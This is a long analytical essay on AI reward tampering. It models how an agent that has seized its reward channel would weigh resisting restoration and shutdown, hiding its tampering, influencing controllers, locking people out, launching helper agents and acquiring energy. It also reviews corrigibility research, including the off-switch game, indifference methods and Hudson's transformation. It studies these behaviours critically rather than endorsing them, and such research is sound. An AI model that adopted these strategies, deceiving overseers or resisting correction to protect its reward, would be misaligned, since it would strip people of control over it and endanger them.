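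The model leaves out a lot. It keeps h constant, although people would probably try hardest just after they discovered the seizure. It also assumes the agent can't seize its reward a second time, although an agent that had done so once might manage it again and would then lose less from restoration. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy* (Potapov, 2026) describes a similar model by Saklakov, in which the agent faces a fixed chance of shutdown at each step and can accept a one-time penalty to end that risk. In the model here, the largest penalty an agent would accept to end its risk is the difference between V and the maximum, or 500 for γ = 0.999, h = 0.001 and b = 0.

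### How far ahead does the agent look?

The discount factor γ applies to each step, so an agent's horizon in real time depends on how long a step lasts. If an agent takes ten steps a second, γ = 0.999 gives it a horizon of about 100 seconds, and an engineer who will arrive tomorrow is no threat to it. To care about the coming year, the same agent would need a γ of about 0.999999997. If each step is a day, γ = 0.999 is enough for a horizon of nearly three years. Whether an agent has a motive to guard against people therefore depends on its horizon in real time, and experiments are needed to find out what horizons trained models have.

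Cohen accepts this limit on his argument, telling Hear This Idea that a sufficiently myopic agent "shouldn't behave this way". He and Hutter suggested in The Conversation that governments might ban agents that use extensive computation to plan over the long term in environments that include people.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, an agent that works in a sealed room with its operator and cares only about reward within the current episode. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back a reply and a reward. The episode ends when the operator opens the door, so BoMAI has received all the reward it cares about before its actions can affect the outside world. Power outside the room is therefore no use to it, even if it knows exactly how to gain that power. BoMAI would need far too much computing power to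 run, but the example shows that great intelligence doesn't give an agent a motive to seize power unless its horizon is long enough. The seal matters too, because an agent with week-long episodes and an internet connection could still gain by keeping people away until the episode ends.

Commercial pressure may push the other way, because people want assistants that remember them and work on long projects. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a design for long-lived personal agents, warns that any mechanism that makes continued operation valuable to an agent also makes termination a loss for it. It proposes, among other safeguards, letting the owner reset the agent's accumulated identity and record, which gives the agent less of a future to protect. The owner would have to do this before the agent could prevent it, because an agent that had seized its reward might see a reset as another form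 of restoration.

Cohen also told Hear This Idea that it would make little difference if the agent maximized its average reward instead of the sum. In the model, such an agent is even harder to satisfy. If h stays constant above zero, people are certain to succeed eventually, and the endless steps at b that follow outweigh the finite number at 1. The long-run average is then b, whether h is one in a hundred or one in a billion, so the agent gains nothing by lowering h to a smaller constant. It has to end the risk, or make it shrink so fast that people may never succeed.

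### Why people are not like asteroids

In the model, asteroids, cosmic rays and Cohen and Hutter's "meddling humans" are all just contributions to h. But they respond differently to defences.

People can adapt to an agent's defences, whereas an asteroid doesn't change course because someone has built a shield. Hardware faults are fairly easy to guard against. Suppose an agent keeps three copies of a memory cell, and each fails with a chance of 1 in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. But a person who finds a flaw in one copy can use it on all three, which raises the chance of losing them all to about 1 in 100. People also learn from failed attempts, share what they find and look for the weakest point. They may build better tools, including other AI systems, so the risk they pose can grow while the agent's defences stay the same.

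But people, unlike asteroids, can be persuaded or bought off, and they may not care what the agent does. An owner might write off a cheap machine that causes no trouble, but will want it back if it occupies a data centre that cost billions. If the agent starts taking electricity from a city, the people who live there will want to stop it too. An agent that tries to make itself safer can therefore give people a new reason to act against it.

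The agent in the model wants its reward to continue, and people matter to it because they can stop it. It doesn't want to dominate anyone, so it doesn't fit the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker is right that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and this does count against assuming that every intelligent system has a goal like this agent's.

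### Does lowering the risk mean removing people?

In the model, the agent has a reason to lower h, but no particular reason to do so by killing people. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes the more general point that if an agent regards its goal as settled and sees no benefit in being corrected, people's power to override it lowers what it can expect to achieve. Whether it responds by removing people, complying, making itself indispensable or influencing them depends on the drawbacks of each option.

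An agent that has seized its reward has several options that are cheaper than removing humanity:

- It could go on doing its job. Its reward is now 1 whatever it does, so the work costs it nothing, and satisfied owners have little reason to look inside the machine. This is enough as long as the work stays good and nobody checks where the reward comes from.
- It could install locks, backups and its own power supply. These may be enough against an owner who doesn't much want the machine back, but probably not against an army.
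- It could win over the people who control the off switch. Clark points out that they are a small fraction of humanity, so influencing them may be cheap even for an agent whose goal includes everyone's welfare. This works until somebody else notices and takes over their authority.
- It could leave. Potapov proposes that an AI could cooperate with people while it still needs their factories, and gradually build up an industrial base on Mars or elsewhere that they can't easily reach. He puts the timescale at decades to a century, so this suits only a patient agent. He also concedes that it could make the reward channel harder to oversee, because distant missions need looser supervision.

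Suppose such measures reduce the restoration risk from 0.01 to 0.0001 per step. With γ = 0.999 and b = 0, the value of the agent's position rises from 91 to 909, about nine-tenths of the maximum. Getting rid of people would add at most 91, and the agent could lose the 909 it already has if the attempt failed. Unless it were very sure of succeeding, it would do better to leave people alone.

The same measures do much less for an agent that looks further ahead. With γ = 0.999999, they bring its value to 9,901 out of a possible 1,000,000. It could still gain the other 99 percent, so it has a strong reason to look for a permanent way to protect its reward. Even then, it needs people to be unable to interfere, which does not necessarily mean killing them. Bengio and colleagues write more cautiously that it may have an incentive to "disempower or eliminate us".

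People also keep the machine running. Bengio and colleagues note that the agent needs electricity and spare parts, and that a rogue AI would depend on human industry for both until robots are as dexterous and common as people. Suppose that people pose a restoration risk of 0.0001 per step, but that without their repairs the machine would have a 0.001 chance per step of breaking down permanently. For the agent with γ = 0.999, killing them would cut the value of its position from 909 to 500. Once robots could do the repairs, the agent would lose this reason to keep people alive, and people could still switch it off.

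## How much energy and material would it want?

A camera pointed at a piece of paper uses a few watts, and running both the camera and the agent's computer might take no more than one power station. But Cohen and Hutter argue in The Conversation that an agent that has seized its reward would compete with people for every usable joule on Earth, because it could always use more energy to fortify its camera. Cohen told the University of Oxford that "it always will" do so.

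The interviewers on Hear This Idea suggested that the agent might settle for less energy and material. It could seal itself in, keep people out and go on showing paper to its camera. Cohen replied by asking what would happen if a comet came.

An AI could use energy and material to protect its reward in many ways. Shielding would stop radiation and small impacts. Robot factories could replace worn parts, and spare cameras and computers in distant places would keep the reward coming if one site failed. Weapons could hold off people and rival machines, while telescopes and surveillance would give early warning of comets and of plots against the system. Stored fuel would let it run for longer. None of this raises the reward at any single step, but it makes the reward more likely to continue.

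People want some of the same energy to grow food, and Cohen told the podcast Hear This Idea that this competition "would be a bad game to lose". He didn't think a second, equally capable agent would help. The two agents would probably share their defences and leave people out, since one comet shield would protect both agents' rewards. The shield would protect people too, but that would help them only if they still had enough energy to live on.

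### What extra energy is worth

How much the agent wants depends on how quickly protection improves as it spends more. Cohen and Hutter's article gives no figures for this, but the model of restoration risk can illustrate it. Suppose that γ = 0.999 and that the agent gets no reward after restoration. It starts with one unit of energy and a restoration risk of 0.001 per step, and the risk falls in proportion to the energy it spends. With E units, the risk is h = 0.001/E, and the value of the agent's position is very nearly

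V = 1,000 × E/(E + 1).

Suppose the agent could risk everything it has to get ten times as much energy. The last column of the table gives the largest chance of losing at which it would still take the gamble.

| Energy (E) | Restoration risk per step (h) | Value (V) | Gain from ten times more energy | Largest acceptable chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 500 | 409 | 45% |
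| 10 | 0.0001 | 909 | 81 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 990 | 8.9 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 999 | 0.9 | 0.09% |

The gain from more energy soon becomes tiny, but it never reaches zero, so Cohen is right that more always helps. With 1,000 units, the agent wouldn't switch its camera off for even one step to install defences ten times as good, because it would lose a reward of 1 in that step and the defences would add only 0.9.

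If one unit is a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station, Earth receives about 174 million units of sunlight (174,000 terawatts). An agent that already used half of this would gain about six millionths of one step's reward by taking the other half. It would not do so if the attempt carried more than about six chances in a billion of losing everything.

The claim "It always will" therefore holds only if the agent can acquire energy with almost no effort, delay or danger. Cohen partly answered this on Hear This Idea by saying that the agent, unlike a person, has no built-in dislike of spending energy. That addresses effort, but delay and danger still matter to the agent because they reduce its expected reward.

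An agent that nobody can resist would face much less danger, but expansion creates new risks. Large construction projects have accidents, and helper machines that run distant mines might malfunction or start to pursue rewards of their own. When the interviewers asked why the agent wouldn't rewrite its own code, Cohen said that once it is at least 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ sure of full reward forever, doing things that nobody has done before becomes less attractive because something might go wrong. The same reasoning should make the agent cautious about taking a planet apart.

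It applies less to the millionth solar panel than to the first, and a careful agent could expand in small steps it has already tested. The agent may also be unsure how safe its present position is, which would make extra protection worth more than the table shows. Still, in this example it would have to keep the total risk from the last doubling below a few parts in a billion. Even a very capable agent may be unable to make a physical project that safe.

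### Patience and stubborn risks

The returns in the table diminish because the agent discounts the future. An agent that doesn't discount can expect 1/h steps of reward, which is 1,000 steps with one unit of energy, 10,000 with ten and 100,000 with a hundred. Each tenfold increase in energy makes its position ten times as valuable, so it would accept up to a 90 percent chance of losing everything to get another tenfold increase. An agent with γ = 0.999999 falls in between. It needs 1,000 units to secure half of its maximum, which the agent in the table has from the start.

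Cohen's claim is therefore much stronger for extremely patient agents than for moderately patient ones. An agent that plans a few years ahead might need only a well-guarded building, while one that plans a billion years ahead might want more than a planet. *Michael Cohen*, a short profile by the AI safety organization LawZero, limits the claim to systems that learn how the world works and use that knowledge to plan far ahead.

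The example also assumes that risk falls in proportion to the energy used, but some risks fall much faster. A few spare memory cells protect well against random faults and need hardly any material. Other risks, such as a flaw that every copy of the agent shares, may not fall at all. In both cases, the agent would soon have no use for more energy.

Rivals are harder to plan for, because an agent can't know in advance how strong they will be. *Can the AI be satisfied*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of an AI that wants to defend something until the end of time. It might spend the universe's resources on defences against aliens who could arrive millions of years from now, and no amount of protection would clearly be enough against them. But this motive also requires a very patient agent, since at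 γ = 0.999 a reward 20,000 steps away counts for about two billionths of a reward now.

### Agents that settle for enough

An agent that settled for 99 percent of the maximum could stop at 100 units in the table, long before it had used all the available energy. Its designers would have to apply that 99 percent threshold to its expected total reward. Capping the reward at each step wouldn't help, because the number on the camera is already capped at 1, and the agent wants more energy to make getting that 1 more likely.

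Yudkowsky gives several replies in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). One is that an AI that settles for enough may not stay that way. A lazy person who could build tireless genies to do all the work might find that easiest, and a lazy AI might likewise build a successor that isn't lazy. This is possible, but the AI has no particular reason to choose that plan over a simpler one that also meets its standard. If its designers also told it to prefer the plan that changes the world least, it would have a reason to avoid building such a successor.

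Yudkowsky's reply about commercial incentives is harder to answer. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. Companies want systems that solve hard problems, and training for this rewards persistence. He compares these systems to the chess program Stockfish, which fights for every pawn. A version that gave pawns away once it was sure to win would be no simpler to build. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from the same online supplement, also argues that an AI that is extremely smart but too lazy to reshape the world looks difficult to make.

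The chess comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky draws from it. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, maximized its chance of winning rather than its margin, so when it was well ahead it often gave up points it didn't need. An agent with a bounded reward would similarly have no use for extra resources once its reward was secure, but it would have to keep the reward secure indefinitely and may never be certain that it had done enough.

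The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also argues that a single open-ended goal would give an AI a use for all the energy and material it could get, even if one nuclear power plant could satisfy most of its goals. Similarly, a person's wish for oxygen is easy to satisfy, but the same person may also want to make the world better, and there is always more to do. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could use more energy to guard the car from anyone who might repaint it.

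This is a good reason not to expect a trained system to stop wanting things just because its reward is secure. The danger from the remaining goal depends on how much the agent cares about it. An agent that cares only slightly won't risk its secure reward for the goal, but it may still take whatever resources it can get without that risk.

### A reward with no upper limit

So far the reward has never exceeded 1 per step. If the designers set no limit, an agent that controls the reward channel would want to increase its reward as well as protect it, and it would need memory to store the larger number. In ordinary binary notation, each extra bit roughly doubles the largest number that can be stored, so 10 bits can store any number up to 1,023 and 20 bits any number up to about a million.

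Memory needs matter and energy. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the limits of an "ultimate laptop", the best computer that physics allows with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. The essay *on eating the sun* explains that the computer's energy, most of it in the form of mass, limits both how fast it can calculate and how much it can store. The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, so the essay calls it "the most nutritious thing that's reasonably close".

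An unbounded reward would also make the agent more willing to take risks. An agent that has secured 99.9 percent of the maximum of a bounded reward has almost nothing to gain from a gamble. If the reward is unbounded, ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand, so the agent would accept a plan with only a 1 in 500 chance of getting them, even if failure meant losing everything.

Designers can avoid this case fairly easily by capping the reward, as Cohen and Hutter do with their magic box. Ordinary computers also store numbers in a fixed amount of space. The most common format for decimals uses 64 bits and has a maximum of about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. To go further, the agent would have to replace the format, and the part of it that chooses actions would have to treat the new, larger numbers as more reward. If it could change the format freely, it might also pick a notation that writes enormous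 numbers in a few symbols, which would take much less memory.

### Would people get a share?

People need very little energy by astronomical standards. Yudkowsky calculates in his essay for MIRI that 800 gigawatts would power everyone alive, at about 100 watts per body. Farming takes far more sunlight than that, because crops turn only a small part of the light they receive into food. But the whole Earth catches only about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light.

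Yudkowsky doesn't think an AI would spare humanity just because it could do so with a tiny share of its energy. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its energy by leaving a hole to keep Earth lit. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault doesn't send $77 to everyone who would like it.

Trade might give the AI a reason to leave people some sunlight. The economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But Yudkowsky points out that Ricardo's result doesn't guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to live on. Many horses were slaughtered after cars arrived, even though they could still work. The AI would gain by leaving people their sunlight only if they could use it to produce more of what the AI wants than the AI could.

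The point about Arnault is correct for an agent that maximizes only reward. Such an agent doesn't value people's survival for its own sake, so it would take their energy if doing so had no downside for the agent and made the camera even slightly safer. But the gain is small, so even a small reason not to take the energy can outweigh it.

Suppose the agent from the table has all of Earth's sunlight and considers leaving people a tenth of it, which is more than now falls on all the world's cropland. It would lose less than a millionth of one step's reward. Leaving that tenth would be the better choice if taking it carried more than about one chance in 1.5 billion of losing everything. But if leaving people alive added more than about one chance in 1.5 trillion per step that they would regain the reward channel, the agent would lose more from that danger than from the missing energy. For this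 agent, people's power to interfere is therefore a much stronger motive to act against them than the energy they use. For an agent that doesn't discount at all, a tenth of the energy is worth a tenth of everything, so competition for energy is a serious motive by itself.

People could also die even if the agent doesn't want all the available energy. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even an AI that would be satisfied with a few solar systems has to start on Earth, and the easiest way to reach the others might be to strip Earth of its resources and leave it uninhabitable. Humans don't hate chimpanzees, but have endangered them in much the same way by taking their land and wood. The danger depends on how much the agent wants, though. The agent in the table secures 99.9 percent of its maximum with 1,000 gigawatts, about a twentieth of the energy people use now. Taking that much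 would cause shortages and conflict, but it wouldn't make the planet uninhabitable.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, accepts that AIs with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a side effect of industrial growth. But it argues that keeping people alive would probably delay that growth by less than a month and reduce the resources the AIs could eventually reach by less than a billionth, so even very slight care for people might be enough for AIs to spare them. Greenblatt thinks it about 85 percent likely that AIs would have some motive to spare people, either because training left them with it or because someone else, perhaps aliens, would compensate them. He puts the chance of human extinction after an AI takeover at about 25 percent and expects about half of the people alive to die. All of these numbers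 are guesses, and a reader who commented on the post guessed that the chance of AIs caring even a little was at most 10 to 15 percent.

An AI that cares slightly about people would leave them a small share of resources only if its other goals have diminishing returns. If it always has an equally good use for another galaxy, it might refuse to give one up for people it hardly cares about. An agent that only protects a bounded reward does have steeply diminishing returns, unless it is extremely patient, so even slight concern for people might be enough for it to leave them a share. But a strict reward maximizer has no such concern, so Greenblatt's argument applies to it only if sparing people somehow helps its reward. He also warns that impatient AIs, or AIs racing one another to expand, might be unwilling to accept even a short delay. And an AI that cared only slightly might still boil the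 oceans and keep the survivors in a shelter.

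## Would it resist people who try to restore the intended reward?

People who discover that an AI has seized its reward can correct it by shutting it down, giving it a different goal, or restoring the reward channel, for instance by peeling the paper off the camera's lens. Most research on correction concerns the first two.

After people restore the intended reward, the agent keeps running and pursuing a high number from the camera, but it has to earn that number as intended. It therefore has less to lose, and less reason to resist, than if people shut it down, which would end its pursuit of the goal without changing the goal itself. Giving it a new goal would keep it working, but for something its present goal may not value at all. A method that makes the agent accept shutdown or a new goal may not make it accept restoration, because someone who peels off a piece of paper has neither switched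 the agent off nor changed its goal.

### What a correctable agent would do

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They list four requirements:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
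3. It repairs safety measures such as shutdown buttons if they break, or at least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

A corrigible agent that found a piece of paper over its own lens would presumably remove it or report it.

An ordinary maximizer has reason to resist having its goal changed. Suppose it maximizes some measure U, and its programmers want to replace U with U\*. The agent judges every plan by U, including the plan of letting them go ahead. A future version that pursues U\* will usually produce less U, so the plan scores badly. Soares and colleagues point out that this remains true even if the agent learns that the programmers meant to give it U\* all along. It may then have reason to act as if it pursued U\* until it is strong enough to prevent the change. Similarly, an agent that has seized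 its reward may know that nobody wanted the paper to count, but knowing this doesn't lower the number that the camera reads.

If programmers penalize deception and resistance, the agent has reason to look for ways of influencing them that the definition of "deception" misses. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element, when a sensible engineer would redesign the heating coil. They want an agent that has no incentive to resist.

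### The off-switch game

One way to remove the incentive to resist is to leave the agent unsure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or press the off switch.

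Suppose a household robot is considering throwing out a pile of old papers. It thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its owner would be glad, which is worth 10, and a 40 percent chance that the papers are important, in which case throwing them out is worth −10. Its three options are worth:

- **Act:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- **Switch itself off:** 0
- **Wait:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the owner knows whether the papers matter and will stop the robot only if they do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the other options if the person chooses rationally, and that it is strictly better if the robot is also unsure whether its action would turn out well or badly.

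Real people make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot should still wait as long as the owner is wrong less than 40 percent of the time. But a robot that is 99 percent sure the owner wants the papers gone gets 9.8 by acting and 9.9 − 10e by waiting, so it will wait only if the owner is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. A robot that is completely sure will not wait if there is any chance that the owner will make a mistake. Sometimes it is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

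### When objections stop being evidence

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three premises behind games of this kind. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out unsure what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

An agent that has settled on "reward is the number I receive" meets none of these conditions. Suppose it expects a total reward of 1,000 if people leave the camera alone and 500 if they restore the intended setup, and its owner objects to the paper. The household robot would take the objection as a sign that its plan was worth less than it had thought. This agent still expects 1,000 if the camera is left alone, whatever its owner thinks. It learns from the objection only that someone may soon come to remove the paper, which gives it a reason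 to lock the door.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse what happens when the person's choice is unrelated to the value of the action. If the switch turns the household robot off at random 40 percent of the time, waiting is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to the robot, compared with 2 for acting. People are a greater threat than a random switch to an agent that has seized its reward, because they would specifically try to undo the arrangement that brings it the most reward.

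In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that resistance is as likely as such arguments suggest. Thorstad notes that an urgent request to shut down is credible evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, which an agent that cares about the outcome should take into account. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something it has found on a walk but prefers to drop it once told to. Concluding that an AI would resist shutdown even when its actions threaten a catastrophe requires assuming that it is badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them.

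This assumption is explicit in the argument about seized rewards, which starts with an agent that pursues only the number. Thorstad's objection is therefore a reason to doubt that training will produce such an agent, but not a reason to doubt that such an agent would resist. He also points out that an AI may have many goals. An AI that wanted reward but also cared what people thought would have to weigh the two, and might give up the camera if people asked firmly enough.

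Designers might try to stop the agent from ever becoming sure of its goal. The off-switch game gives limited support for this, because in the game the robot can learn about its goal only from the person at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, gather the information it needs, and decide for itself. In the story of the magic box, the experiment with the paper is such a source.

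Uncertainty also helps only if the agent is unsure about the right thing. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI built to maximize people's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and want to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

Cohen argues more broadly in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that an agent can still come to believe its goal is to control the physical route by which information reaches it, even if that information is richer than a reward. Designers might, for example, give the agent comparisons between actions or let it watch what people choose. An agent that treated human behaviour only as evidence about human preferences would avoid this problem, but designers would have to ensure that it kept doing so as it learned for itself how the world works.

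Training might also produce deference directly. Clark describes an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that an agent trained to defer to people, and penalized for avoiding shutdown, could become stably corrigible. Clark finds no result that settles whether this would work. The training would not help if the agent defers only to get reward, because it would have no reason to keep deferring once it controls the reward channel.

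### Compensating the agent for correction

Another approach keeps the agent's goal but makes being corrected worth as much to the agent as not being corrected. The simplest version gives the agent a fixed bonus for shutting down when someone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues show that the size of the bonus is hard to get right. If it is too small, the agent has reason to keep people from pressing the button, and if it is too large, the agent has reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm its programmers.

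Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at the University of Oxford, proposed adjusting the bonus to the agent's situation. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that shuts down receives the ordinary value of doing so plus a correction f:

f = E[U_N | no press] − E[U_S | press]

U_N is the agent's utility from normal operation, U_S is its utility from shutting down, and E is the expected value. The correction makes up the whole difference, so the agent won't give up any utility to change the chance of a press.

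The same formula can apply to restoration. The agent that expects 1,000 if people leave it alone and 500 if they restore the reward channel would receive 500 in compensation if they restore it. It could then expect 1,000 either way, and wouldn't give up even one step's reward to protect the camera.

*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) extends this idea to other events, including a human changing the agent's reward function. In its example, a robot checks ages at the door of a concert and gives wristbands to adults. The robot's next job rewards it for serving drinks to people with wristbands, so it gives everyone a wristband in order to serve more drinks. The paper's method gives the robot a corrective reward when it changes jobs, which cancels whatever it stood to gain from the extra wristbands, so it has no reason to hand them out.

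The mathematics allows designers to make the agent indifferent to restoration too, but they have to define restoration. A button press is easy to define, but people might restore a reward channel by removing the paper, replacing a wire, installing a new memory cell or retraining the system. An agent that expects compensation for only some of these would still resist the others.

If the reward channel carries at most 1 per step, it can't deliver compensation of 500 all at once, so designers would have to build the compensation into the part of the program that chooses actions. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* also warns that the compensation is unstable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward. The paper suggests that a small change to the formula could make the compensation more stable.

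Compensation can also make the agent seek correction at the wrong times. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But suppose it first builds an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays untouched only after heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The compensation for a press rises to match, and the agent expects 10 either way. They call this "managing the news". An agent that is compensated when people restore its reward could do the same by making sure they restore it whenever its own scheme is about to fail. If it couldn't trigger the restoration itself, it might cause damage until somebody stepped in.

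### An agent that doesn't mind when it stops

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes instead to remove an agent's preferences between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is the agent's whole history up to shutdown. Such an agent can prefer a good 100-step trajectory to a bad one, but it has no preference between any 10-step trajectory and any 100-step trajectory. It therefore has no reason to use resources to live longer.

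We can use an example to check whether this works for restoration. An agent has seized its reward and gets 1 per step. Unless it guards the camera, people will restore the reward channel after step 5, and it will get 0.5 per step from then on. There is a 90 percent chance that they will shut it down after 10 steps and a 10 percent chance that they will wait until step 100. Guarding the off switch reverses these odds. The agent can guard only one of the two, which reduces its total reward by 1, and it doesn't discount future reward.

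| Option | Total reward in a 10-step life | Total reward in a 100-step life | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard nothing | 7.5 | 52.5 | 12 |
| Guard the off switch | 6.5 | 51.5 | 47 |
| Guard the camera | 9 | 99 | 18 |

An ordinary maximizer chooses by the last column, so it guards the off switch. Thornley's agent compares only lives of the same length. Guarding the switch makes both the short life and the long life worse, so the agent leaves the switch alone. Guarding the camera makes both better, so the agent does that. Thornley's proposal therefore removes the motive to resist shutdown but leaves the motive to resist restoration as strong as before.

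People could get around this by shutting the agent down first and repairing the reward channel while it is off. This works only if the agent doesn't care what happens to the channel after shutdown and people can still reach the switch. If the agent locks everyone out of the building to protect its camera, they can't reach any switch inside. Having several switches in different places would be safer, because the agent would be unlikely to block them all by accident.

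According to Thorstad, Carissa Cullen and colleagues have trained simple agents along these lines. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently in small grid worlds while choosing at random between shorter and longer lives. Thorstad objects that this wastes opportunities. If pressing a button would give the agent enough time to collect a thousand more coins, it would still choose the shorter life about half the time.

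### Helpers that outlast the off switch

Shutting the agent down before repairing the reward channel may also fail if something else is guarding the channel. Cohen's essay describes an agent that acts as if nobody could ever press its off switch, so it doesn't try to stop anyone from pressing it. But if it has secretly started a "helper agent", a second program whose job is to gain power and secure the first agent's reward, the helper will already be running when people press the switch. They then face a powerful agent whose only goal, as Cohen puts it, is to secure "the reward channel to a (possibly powered off) computer".

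Cohen argues that an agent would have reason to prepare for its own absence even if it didn't believe that anyone could switch it off. It could still foresee someone unplugging or bombing it, or a failure in its communications, and a plan that needed its constant attention would have an unnecessary weakness. The agent might let its helpers receive new instructions, but it would have no reason to make them stop when they heard nothing from it. The plan also doesn't need anything that people would recognize as a helper agent, as long as it keeps going by itself.

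Soares and colleagues prove a related result about compensation, whose formula makes an agent ignore what happens after someone presses the shutdown button. In their example, an agent writes software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, but it won't if this takes even slightly more effort, however dangerous the runaway machines would be. They add that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs and take bad gambles.

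*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) offers the best reply, a way to make an agent accept changes to its goal as well as shutdown. The designers first let the agent reliably refuse any correction that arrives through an official channel, so it never has to give anything up to block one. They then score each action by what it would achieve if the agent refused all corrections, and add a small bonus for accepting them.

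For example, suppose a robot can walk straight to its target or first make a detour to disable the shutdown signal. Walking straight there is worth 10 to it if it refuses shutdown and 5 if it accepts, while the detour is worth 8. Under the new scoring, walking straight there is worth 10 if it refuses shutdown and slightly more if it accepts, while the detour is worth 8 or slightly more. The robot therefore walks straight to its target and stops if told to. In Hudson's small grid-world test of this kind, agents trained this way usually behaved as intended, while agents trained with simpler methods almost never did.

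Hudson extends the method to helpers by letting the agent refuse corrections on their behalf too. The agent then values a helper that accepts corrections as much as one that resists them, because the agent's score is calculated as if it will refuse any correction to either. A penalty for building uncorrectable helpers outweighs anything the agent would save by making them that way. Helpers must follow the same rule when they build their own helpers. This answers the objection in principle, since the agent no longer has a reason to leave behind a guard that people can't switch off.

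In practice, the designers must be able to recognize a helper when the agent builds one. Hudson's proof assumes a known list of actions that create uncorrectable agents, but Hudson acknowledges that defining such agents needs more research. If the penalty is large, the agent has reason to look for a way to get a helper's work done without taking a listed action. Cohen points to this weakness in remarking that the plan may not involve a recognizable helper.

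Hudson also considers an agent that values the stream of rewards itself. The method gives the reward after the agent has chosen an action but before it carries the action out, and the agent cares only about that immediate reward. Tampering with the reward channel would therefore come too late to raise it. But the size of the reward still depends on an estimate of how well the action serves the original goal. If that estimate has come to include the number on the camera, the agent will still choose to seize the camera and guard it against anyone who tries to peel off the paper. Hudson argues that training would tend to eliminate such an estimate.

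Even if it didn't, the agent would accept a new goal sent through the official channel. People could send one that gives it no reason to guard the camera, and then remove the paper. This would work only if they noticed the problem before it did permanent damage and the official channel still worked.

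## Is this one case of a general tendency to seek power?

An agent guarding a camera it has seized to control its reward has reason to keep running, keep people away and store energy. An AI built to play chess or make paperclips might have reason to do the same, because these steps help with almost any goal. Theorists call this idea instrumental convergence. If it is right, seizing the reward is only one of many ways an AI could come into the same conflict with people. The argument about seized rewards could still hold even if the general idea is wrong, because it concerns only one goal.

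### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would protect itself, protect its goal and acquire resources, unless its designers took care to prevent this. In his talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it tries to stay on. Omohundro predicted that it would behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess", because more computers and energy would help it play more and it would have no reason to care whom it hurt to get them.

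His paper also covers counterfeit utility, where a system fakes its own success. The chess robot counts its wins in a register. If its goal is to maximize that count, it can stop playing and just increase the number. But a false count doesn't help it win actual games, so if winning is its goal, it will protect the register from corruption. Omohundro's argument that an AI would refuse to fake its own score, which answers the Lebowski theorem, depends on this distinction.

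The story of the magic box suggests why an agent trained on reward could be an exception. Such an agent may conclude that its goal had always been the register. It would then lose interest in chess, but it would still have most of Omohundro's other drives, because someone could reset the register or cut the power.

One of those drives, the drive to make copies of oneself, may work differently in an agent that seeks reward. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) says that a system can protect itself by making copies and spreading them out, so that losing one matters less. This suits a robot that wants chess games to happen, since a copy's games count as much as its own. But if an agent wants a high number in its own memory, a copy with a separate memory brings it no extra reward. The copy could guard the original, but might also compete with it for energy.

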